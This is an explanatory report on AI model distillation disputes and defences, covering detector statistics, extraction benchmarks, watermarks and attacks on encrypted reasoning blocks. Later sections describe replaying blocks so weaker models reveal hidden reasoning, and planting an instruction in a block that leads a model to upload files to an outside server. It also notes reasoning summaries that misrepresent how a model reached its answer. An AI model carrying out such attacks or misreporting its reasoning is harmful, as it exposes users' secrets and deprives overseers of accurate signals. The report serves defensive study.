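The advisory's account of DeepSeek does not fit the calendar. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on twelve US models to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

| Model named as a source | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
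| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

The list also contains "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not exact names of OpenAI models.

Part of the claim could still be true if "R1 and V3" includes later versions. DeepSeek released an upgraded R1 in May 2025, according to Alibaba Cloud documentation (2025), and DeepSeek's change log dates V3.1 to 21 August and V3.2-Exp to 29 September. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May version of R1, and Claude Sonnet 4 to V3.1. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released on the same day as V3.2-Exp, which was too late to contribute to that version and well after mid-2025. The agencies may have combined a list of every model DeepSeek queried with a narrower finding about two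 of its products.

The original R1, whose reported low cost started the dispute, could not have been trained on answers from any of the later models. It could have been trained partly on GPT-4o's answers, and there is some older evidence of copying from OpenAI. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

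The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went public on 1 July 2026 and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's joking response: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". Two weeks is far too short to build such a model, though it might allow a late round of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because a great deal of work follows the stage at which a teacher's answers help most. According to Anthropic's September report, the vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed in the ten-day period went to Opus, a different Claude model, so the report doesn't settle the matter in the agencies' favour either.

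The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so learning from it requires no fraudulent account.

### The argument over legitimacy

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that US firms also use, and said some of those firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies.

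Much of this is undisputed. Anthropic and the three US agencies describe distillation as a legitimate method, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the US company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. But Kimi K2.5 is an open model that others may lawfully learn from, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their outputs. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson did not address the false identities and stolen credentials, which are the least defensible part of the alleged conduct.

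It is legally unclear whether this kind of copying is theft. Experts quoted by Shen noted that a model's output is not copyrighted, and Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically collected outputs count as trade secrets. US developers have also faced complaints about the sources of their own training data. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's accusations alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries.

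### What the answers would cost

Anthropic did not disclose how many tokens the February campaigns used. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for text written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole 16 million exchanges would cost between

16,000,000 × 10,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $2.4 million

and

16,000,000 × 25,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $6 million

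The actual cost may have been lower, because prompt tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens and proxies may pay with stolen cards or share flat-rate subscriptions. It would have been higher with a more expensive Claude model. By the same method, DeepSeek's February exchanges would cost at most about $56,000, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost between $23 million and $57 million.

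For comparison, DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for training V3. That figure excludes earlier research, and the US agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Wildeford and Bearman cite an estimate in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Buying $6 million of answers would cost about 0.03% of that. A lab that can afford to train a large model can therefore afford the queries at full price, so a provider can't rely on its prices to deter copying. But the comparison doesn't show that $6 million of answers can replace billions of dollars of research, since the lab must still pay for its base model and later reinforcement learning.

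### How much of the progress distillation explains

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. The volume of exchanges is weak evidence that a lab benefited from distillation, because it can also use millions of exchanges to clean data or answer its customers.

In February, Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to matter, since Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set held 20 billion. He still did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities, and by August he thought it was becoming less important. The September counts weaken his point about DeepSeek's volume, but they don't affect his main technical argument, which is that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's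 final performance than it used to, and that the model must do most of that learning on text it generates itself.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes frontier models' answers as an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that labs with little computing power find new methods faster than labs with a lot of it, which gives some reason to suspect that those keeping up have outside help. That help could be distillation, but it could also be published ideas that they reproduce. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions against the accused firms, concede that the amount of capability transferred is unclear and disputed.

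Distillation probably saves these labs time and money, especially when they enter a field where US models are well ahead, but the public evidence doesn't support calling it the core of their work. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access would probably be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

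## Detecting and limiting copying campaigns

A provider can first try to stop a copying campaign when someone opens an account. After that, it can look for suspicious patterns in the queries, alter the answers to make them less useful for training a surrogate, or hide a signal in them. Once a suspect model is on the market, the provider can test it for signs of copying. All of these measures are difficult because individual requests in a campaign look like ordinary ones, and most customers who send a great many requests are honest.

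### Accounts and the links between them

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. CyberInsider lists further signs from the advisory, such as automated activity around the clock and shared accounts that connect from several internet addresses.

None of these signs is proof of copying. A start-up launching a product can also hit its limit on the first day, and its software runs at night. Some customers have permission to distil. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) mentions developers who authorise distillation to adapt models to specialised fields such as the life sciences.

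Honest accounts also vastly outnumber the others, so even an accurate check mostly flags the wrong people. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts collude in copying, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

guilty accounts flagged = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

innocent accounts flagged = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

share of flags that are right = 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

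A provider that banned every flagged account would lose more than ten honest customers for each copier.

Linking accounts can improve this a great deal. Suppose the accounts fall into groups of ten that share a payment card or a registration pattern, so that 100 groups belong to campaigns and 99,900 do not. The provider now acts only when the detector flags at least three accounts in a group. If false alarms occur independently, an innocent group reaches three with probability

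1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 − 45 × 0.01^2 × 0.99^8 ≈ 0.000114

That comes to about 11 innocent groups. Nearly all of the 100 colluding groups reach three, so about 90% of the flagged groups are colluding.

The gain depends on false alarms being independent. Ten employees of one company may all run the same unusual program, in which case the detector flags all ten or none. If every group were like this, only about 8.7% of flagged groups would be guilty, as before. Links between accounts are therefore most useful when honest customers would have no reason to share them, as when accounts in different names pay with the same stolen card.

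Copiers try to hide the links between their accounts. According to CyberInsider, the agencies describe systems that automatically strip identifying metadata and switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Linked accounts may also trace back to a reseller instead of a laboratory. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports a House committee's finding that vendors on the Chinese shopping site Taobao openly resell accounts, with 50,000 transactions on the top listings. A cluster of accounts can therefore include many users who are breaking the provider's terms but aren't training models.

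### Patterns in the stream of queries

The better detectors judge many queries at once. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a window of 1,500 queries with past honest traffic. A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

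MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within honest traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If all three averages are 0.40, the result is 0. A window of medical exam questions might have an average similarity of 0.60 within itself and 0.35 to honest traffic, which gives 0.60 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest traffic with other honest traffic, so it needs no examples of attacks.

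Liu, Guo and Dong tested this on fourteen pairings of attack queries with honest ones:

| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Even at these rates, three in four flags in the example above would be wrong, since 0.3% of 999,000 innocent accounts is about 3,000. The detector is also much weaker on small windows. On five of the pairings, it flagged 93.6% of 1,500-query windows with 10% attack queries, but only 4.8% of 100-query windows. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so an average account would not fill a 1,500-query window. The provider has to pool queries from linked accounts to use the detector at full strength.

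An attacker can choose queries that resemble honest traffic. In one test, this reduced detection at the 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 76% to 67%. A provider that copiers have already targeted faces a worse problem, because the past traffic it uses as a reference for honest use may contain attack queries. When attack queries made up 5% of this reference traffic, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest windows.

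The 0.3% figure also comes from favourable conditions. The honest test windows came from the same datasets as the honest reference traffic, while the attack queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text derived from Wikipedia. A detector can therefore do well on this test by detecting a change of subject. Honest customers in unusual lines of business would also send queries on different subjects, and the test doesn't measure how often they would trigger an alarm.

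### Six attacks under the same conditions

In October 2026 the same research group published much less favourable results for its detector in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared six attacks and ten defences, assuming an attacker who sees only text. In the attacks, the teacher was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and the surrogate was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, both already trained to follow instructions. Four of the attacks took their queries from a shared pool, of which 80% came from real users' chatbot conversations and the rest from eleven public datasets of questions and problems.

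With 1,000 queries each, the attacks produced these surrogates:

| Attack | How it works | Average accuracy on six tests | Similarity to teacher's answers | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains directly on the answers | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Puts queries into templates and keeps only the extracted answer | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | Repeatedly compares the teacher's answers with the surrogate's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
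| SODA | Starts from the SeqKD surrogate, then trains it to prefer the teacher's answer to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | Trains the surrogate against a second model that tries to tell its answers from the teacher's | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | Expands three starting questions through templates and follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

The similarity score compares the meaning of the two models' answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts, and is about 0 for unrelated text. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that repeat within an answer. Plain training on the teacher's answers did as well as any more elaborate method. Model Leeching matched the accuracy of plain training, but its answers were not very similar to the teacher's, so a provider can't use similarity to judge how much skill a rival has copied.

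It is unclear whether these surrogates learned much. Liu and colleagues give no accuracy for the surrogate before extraction, and the 8-billion-weight Llama could already answer many of the test questions. More queries hardly helped. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. With 10,000 queries, its similarity to the teacher had fallen to 0.139 and 46% of its four-word sequences were repeats. The researchers did not retune the trained part of the surrogate for each number of queries, but a rival who saw this repetition would change the settings and try again.

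The benchmark's largest query budget was one-fifteenth the size of the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February disclosure, and about 1/15,000 the size of the Alibaba campaign. The defence experiments all used 1,000 queries. The benchmark is useful for comparing methods under equal conditions, but it can't show what a laboratory gains from millions of answers or how well a defence would work at that scale.

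Liu and colleagues tested three query detectors, MMD and the older PRADA and SEAT, on batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose generated follow-up questions form a distinctive pattern. But MMD caught none of the 20 batches of SeqKD's natural queries, and PRADA and SEAT caught one each. The detectors probably missed these batches because SeqKD's queries were mostly ordinary user requests. The small batch size is probably not the main reason, because the June study found that MMD caught nearly all undiluted attack traffic even in windows of 100. A company that forwards its own customers' questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, has a steady supply of ordinary requests.

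The benchmark's false-alarm rates mean very little because they were measured on only four honest batches. A detector that raises no alarm on any of the four could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

### Answers that teach a surrogate less

If a provider suspects an account but isn't sure, it can keep answering and try to make the answers poor training material. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) uses a stand-in student to steer the choice of tokens towards text that trains a surrogate badly. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite the complete answer before release. The teacher here was Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, and the surrogate was the 7-billion-weight base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The surrogates reached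 these accuracies:

| Attack | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only ADS against QEDKS changed the result by more than about one point, and ADS slightly helped SODA. The benchmark reports no spread over repeated runs, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A provider also can't choose which attack it faces, and training that compares the teacher's answer with the surrogate's own may learn from text that would harm a surrogate trained to imitate it directly.

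In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) keep the answers correct but try to waste the copier's queries. Their honeypot is a network of 1,500 true but useless facts per subject, such as facts about obsolete medical theories. When a session looks suspicious, the server adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to each answer. If the attacker's software picks its next question from names in the last answer, it then asks about that topic and is led to three more.

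They tested this on GPT-4.1 with 500 queries in medicine, finance and law. The surrogate's average agreement with the teacher fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. None of the 8,242 legitimate questions triggered the trap, but these were exam-style benchmark questions, and real customers' sessions are messier. An older method that perturbs the answers themselves reduced accuracy for honest users by 2.1%.

The honeypot works poorly against the kind of campaign providers have described. It scores suspicion separately in each session, and when the attacker split 500 medical queries over 20 sessions, the reduction in agreement fell from 8.2 points to 1.1, which is within the variation between runs. It has almost no effect on a rival who works through a fixed list of prompts, because that rival never follows the bait. The suspicion score also depends on the attacker's total query budget, which a real provider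 would have to guess.

The three US agencies recommend the simpler measure of changing the responses that suspected copiers receive. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a provider might give them less reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a changed style. CyberInsider adds that the provider might send their requests to a less capable model, and that this advice applies to high-confidence cases. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, who could then look for a way around the change.

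The alterations may not stay secret for long, because the agencies also report that copiers run quality checks to detect altered answers. A copier's usual tests of generated code would also remove any code the alterations broke. Correct answers in a different style would pass those checks, but they still contain most of what the copier wanted.

A customer wrongly suspected of copying may get a worse model than the one they are paying for. A software company might spend weeks looking for a fault in its own product because the model behind it has become worse at reasoning. In the base-rate example, silently changing the model for every flagged account would affect 9,990 honest customers. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but a provider can only tell the evaluators it recognises, and large-scale testing looks much like copying. SecureWorld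 points out that now the advisory is public, any heavy user might reasonably wonder whether their model has been silently downgraded.

A flag from one detector is not enough reason to secretly degrade a customer's service. An identity check or a temporary limit is a better first step, because an honest customer can see it and object. Secret degradation is easier to justify for a group of accounts that the provider has already linked through other evidence, such as stolen payment cards.

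### Signals hidden in the answers

A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that only the holder of a secret key can detect. A surrogate trained on watermarked answers may reproduce the pattern, which would reveal where its training data came from. This could work even when a laboratory buys transcripts instead of querying the model itself.

Radioactivity, one of the three methods in the benchmark, uses the preceding tokens and the key to select a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, then adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. If they together had a probability of 25%, they now have

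0.25e² / (0.25e² + 0.75) ≈ 71%

To test a suspect model, the provider generates N tokens with it and counts the number g that fall in the selected quarter. An unrelated model should score about N/4, and the distance from that, in standard deviations, is

z = (g − 0.25N) / √(0.1875N)

Even a faint trace would show in a long enough text. If the surrogate chose selected tokens 27% of the time over 10,000 tokens, z would be about 4.6, and an unrelated model would score that high by chance about twice in a million tests.

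In practice the trace was missing. Liu and colleagues trained surrogates on marked and on unmarked answers and calculated the probability of getting such a result by luck, the p-value:

| Attack | Surrogate trained on unmarked answers | Surrogate trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test would wrongly flag two surrogates that were not trained on any marked answers and miss two of the three that were. The QEDKS result is alarming because it looks like overwhelming evidence. The error may have occurred because the formula treats tokens as independent draws, which they are not when text repeats the same phrases.

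The two other methods did no better. Antidistillation fingerprinting left no detectable trace in SeqKD or SODA surrogates and an insignificant one in QEDKS. GINSEW, which embeds a periodic signal, had signal-to-noise ratios below 10⁻¹⁹ with and without the mark. However, a thousand answers is a small training set, and a surrogate trained on millions of marked answers would have many more chances to learn the pattern.

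Copiers can also rewrite the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tried paraphrasing them and translating them into French and back, with the Llama models. Back-translation moved the Radioactivity result from 0.309 to 0.797, closer to that of an unmarked surrogate, but the mark hadn't been detectable even without it. Back-translation also reduced accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy by only two points, although it more than halved the similarity to the teacher.

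Even a reliable mark would prove only that the suspect model was trained on marked text. It would not show who collected the text, because customers post model answers on the public web.

### Testing a suspect model for its origin

A provider that never marked its answers can still compare a suspect model's behaviour with its own model's. DuFFin, the benchmark's tenth defence, puts the same multiple-choice questions to both and measures how often they choose the same option. Liu and colleagues used 508 questions:

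| Model | Trained on the teacher's answers in the experiment? | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 0.705 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 0.547 |
| QEDKS surrogate | Yes | 0.467 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the surrogates' starting point | No | 0.278 |
| SODA surrogate | Yes | 0.254 |
| SeqKD surrogate | Yes | 0.252 |

If the test worked, the three copies would score highest. In the twelve pairings of a copy with another model, the copy scores higher only twice, which is worse than guessing. Agreement on exam questions depends heavily on how accurate a model is, because two models that both know the right answer will agree. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also comes from the same developer as the teacher, so shared training may explain some of its score.

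The table also includes the benchmark's only measurement of a surrogate before extraction. On these questions, the SeqKD and SODA surrogates were slightly further from the teacher after extraction with 1,000 answers than before it, which adds to the doubt about how much the attacks transferred.

### Sharing indicators between providers

A campaign that spreads its requests over several providers may look small to each one. If two providers compare card fingerprints or proxy addresses, they can find links that neither could find alone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies had begun doing this through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they founded with Microsoft. The threat information that members exchange can include suspected actors, attack methods and technical indicators, according to the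 Forum's *Information Sharing*.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also want cloud platforms and API aggregators to take part in the exchange, which makes sense because they may hold customer details that the model's provider never sees. But SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't name anyone to convene the exchange or explain what legal protection companies would have. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so a customer whom one provider wrongly flags could lose access to several services. A shared indicator should therefore include the evidence behind it and an expiry date.

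The US government has begun to consider penalties. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill would require official assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The White House issued its memo on distillation a day later. ASIS International reports that the White House promised to share information about foreign campaigns with US companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them.

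Imposing sanctions requires much firmer attribution than suspending an account. The watermark and origin tests in the October benchmark are far too unreliable to provide it, so for now a case against a named company has to rely mainly on account records, payments and network traces.

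## Protecting reasoning that the service hides from its customers

A model's hidden reasoning may be more useful than its answers to someone trying to copy the model. It contains the attempts, corrections and intermediate steps that the answer leaves out, so a surrogate trained on it can learn how to reach a solution. The Frontier Model Forum counts the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now show customers at most a summary of the reasoning.

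OpenAI tested how much a summary holds back, as part of the work behind OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), it trained two copies of one model on coding and defensive security work by an Astra-class model. One copy saw summaries of the reasoning and the other saw the full text. After a little reinforcement learning, both took two cybersecurity tests:

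| Test | Tokens allowed for reasoning | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

Training on full reasoning helped when the student could think at length, but training on summaries worked better when it could think only briefly. OpenAI used only one starting model and one training procedure, and plans to try others.

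A copier can also try to rebuild the hidden reasoning from what the API shows. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a model to write plausible full reasoning from the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini. A small Qwen model trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on a set of maths problems, against 68.4% for one trained on answers alone.

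Providers also hide the reasoning for safety. They avoid training models to keep harmful subjects out of it, because a model might then learn to disguise its reasoning, and monitors would lose a warning sign. The reasoning can therefore contain details that the answer rightly omits. Hiding it may also have a legal benefit. LawAI argues that ordinary outputs hardly qualify as trade secrets, since anyone with an account can get them, but that full non-public reasoning could qualify.

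### Why the customer holds the encrypted block

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. Suppose the travel company's assistant works out which flights a traveller's ticket allows, then calls the airline's system to check for seats. When the airline's reply arrives, the model should not have to work out the ticket rules again.

The provider could store the reasoning between the two requests, but storage costs money, and some customers require the provider to retain nothing. Many APIs therefore encrypt the reasoning and return it with the reply as an unreadable block. The customer's program sends the block back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) describes this arrangement at OpenAI and Anthropic.

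No provider had published the details of its encryption by July 2026, but the blocks behave like authenticated encryption with associated data. In that scheme the server computes

(C, t) = Enc_K(N, A, R)

Here R is the reasoning, K is the provider's secret key, and N is a number that the server uses only once with that key. A is the associated data, which stays readable but can't be changed unnoticed. The results are the ciphertext C and a short tag t. When the block comes back, the server checks the tag against the rest of the block and rejects the block if a single bit has changed. Without K, a customer can't read R, alter it or make a valid block of their own.

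But an exact copy of a valid block has a valid tag, so the server will accept it anywhere unless A ties it to a context. If A contains only a version number, a block from Alice's conversation on Monday will pass in Bob's on Tuesday. Adding Alice's account number to A prevents this, because the server can check the tag using the account number of whoever is logged in, and the check will fail for Bob.

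### Replay across conversations, users and models

In May 2026, Green reported that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks in other conversations and other accounts. In one test, a number from the reasoning in one account appeared in a reply to another account. He inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers. However, he could not reliably get a model to reveal a block's contents. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce what he reported, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

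Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, but their cheaper models refuse less reliably. Panfilov and colleagues took a block of hidden reasoning from a strong model and passed it to a weaker model from the same provider. The weaker model wrote out the contents, so the researchers did not have to persuade the strong model to disclose them.

In tests in early July, every Gemini model tested could read the others' reasoning blocks, and the GPT-5.6 models could read those of earlier GPT generations. Claude models could also read one another's blocks, except Fable 5's. Only Fable 5 could read those, so Anthropic had already isolated that model.

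Nobody outside the providers has the original reasoning, so Panfilov and colleagues checked their copies by length. They gave each source model 120 programming problems and divided the number of tokens recovered by the number of reasoning tokens the API reported. They report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of the copies within 5% of the original length. Most of the copies are probably close to the originals, because a model inventing the text would have no obvious way to stop at the right point. However, equal length doesn't prove that every word is right.

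They estimated that decoding 10,000 blocks of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720, or 7 cents a block. An attacker who collects blocks that other people have published pays nothing for the strong model's work and sends that model no queries that the provider could notice.

### Secrets inside published sessions

Developers often publish records of agent sessions so that others can reproduce or continue the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, as labelled by an AI judge. Much of the personal data came from benchmarks that give the agent an invented identity, but sessions from real users still yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

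Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but a session has many blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one item. Asking an agent to anonymise a session was a common cause of leaks, because the model's hidden reasoning listed the values it had to remove. Of 704 private items from real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible text, so those users could not have found them by reading what they published.

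Replay also lets an attacker plant instructions in a victim's conversation. In one demonstration, researchers put into a block an instruction to back up presentations to an outside server, then moved the block into a new conversation. The model treated the block as its own earlier reasoning. When asked for a program to add a slide, it wrote one that also uploaded the file. A person who resumes a shared session could receive such an instruction without any visible sign of it.

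### Binding the block to its context

The fault was that the tag protected the contents of a block and left out the circumstances in which it was valid. Panfilov and colleagues propose adding the user, the conversation and the preceding block to the associated data:

h_(n+1) = H(user ∥ conversation ∥ H(r_n ∥ s₂) ∥ s₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ∥ joins pieces of text. r_n is the reasoning in block n, and s₁ and s₂ are extra values mixed into the hashes. The result goes into the associated data of the next block, so moving that block or changing the reasoning before it makes the check fail.

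Each check stops a different kind of misuse:

| Check | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| User | Decoding a block taken from someone else | Decoding one's own blocks |
| Conversation and preceding block | Moving a single block elsewhere | Replaying a whole conversation in order |
| Model | Giving a strong model's block to a weaker one | Persuading the strong model itself |
| Retired keys | Decoding blocks already published | Nothing with old blocks, including honest continuation |

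Strict binding hinders honest customers who branch a conversation, shorten a long one or switch to a cheaper model. Panfilov and colleagues propose letting a branch inherit the history up to the point where it splits, and renewing archived blocks once the owner has proved their identity. They also suggest never accepting a block twice, but this is harder to fit into the design because the server would need a list of used blocks and clients normally resend earlier blocks at every turn.

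If a provider gives customers the reasoning in encrypted blocks, some model must still read them, and a customer may persuade that model to repeat what it has read. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden". A provider could avoid the problem by storing the reasoning on its own servers and giving the customer a random reference number, or by deleting the reasoning after each turn.

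All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks had stopped working by August. The main fix was to make a block valid only in its own conversation and only for the model that produced it.

### The July 2026 campaign

Someone was already using the weakness on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to the first week of July, about a month after Green's post. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model write it out, without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

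Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded. Users averaged about four prompts each over the two days, so a limit on each account would have caught very little.

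OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and declined to give more detail "for security reasons". OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Researchers were testing the same weakness in early July, so the pattern of requests alone would not be enough to identify a rival.

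Panfilov and colleagues looked for traces of copied reasoning in Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 30 questions, they started K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and let K3 write the rest. This made K3's answers share more short phrases with Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions, but hardly changed the answers of another open model, Inkling. The researchers say this can't establish distillation, and it doesn't show who ran the campaign against OpenAI. K3 launched on 15 July, so reasoning taken at the campaign's peak came too late for that release.

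### What OpenAI changed by November

OpenAI described its new defences on 20 November, three days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. The API now ties each block to the message history before it, and drops the reasoning if the customer changes an earlier message. Older, less protected model families can no longer read newer models' blocks. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse extraction attempts, and added classifiers, which are models that label requests and outputs as permitted or forbidden. The output classifiers also check the values the model passes to outside tools, since it could otherwise reveal its reasoning through a tool call.

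In OpenAI's tests, the average success rate of extraction attacks fell sharply:

| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the tests were internal and automated. Six attacking models adapted their approach to what they saw, using only information available to an outside customer. The average doesn't show how well the best attacker did. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two columns, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the binding contributed.

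If every attempt had the same chance of success, collecting 10,000 pieces of earlier reasoning would have taken about 18,500 attempts at a 54% success rate and would take 5 million at 0.2%. Even 5 million is less than half the number of requests that DeepSeek sent Claude in two weeks of July, which Anthropic puts at over 12 million. OpenAI therefore still has to find and close the accounts involved, and it says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands each week.

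Protecting hidden reasoning also causes problems for honest developers. A program that replaces old messages with summaries or shortens tool results now loses the reasoning that followed the edited text. The model then has to reason again, which costs more, takes longer and can worsen the answer. OpenAI recommends adding to the conversation history without editing it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations.

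OpenAI did not publish how often its defences wrongly block requests. According to 日本時事新聞, when Anthropic announced similar defences on 12 October, it said they wrongly blocked less than 0.1% of requests. It also said the amount of reasoning extracted on its own platform had fallen to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level, or less. A business sending 100,000 requests a day could still have up to 100 wrongly blocked, and Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks.

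### What customers can no longer check

In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to supervise agents. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that the agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a customer may notice the problem only after the agent has deleted something.

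Providers can reply that customers still get a summary, and that OpenAI's experiment gives some reason to withhold the rest. But Panfilov and colleagues found many misleading summaries. On one competition problem, Opus 4.8 began by recognising the question and stating the correct answer, but the summary described an orderly calculation, which would have misled a customer about how the model reached its answer.

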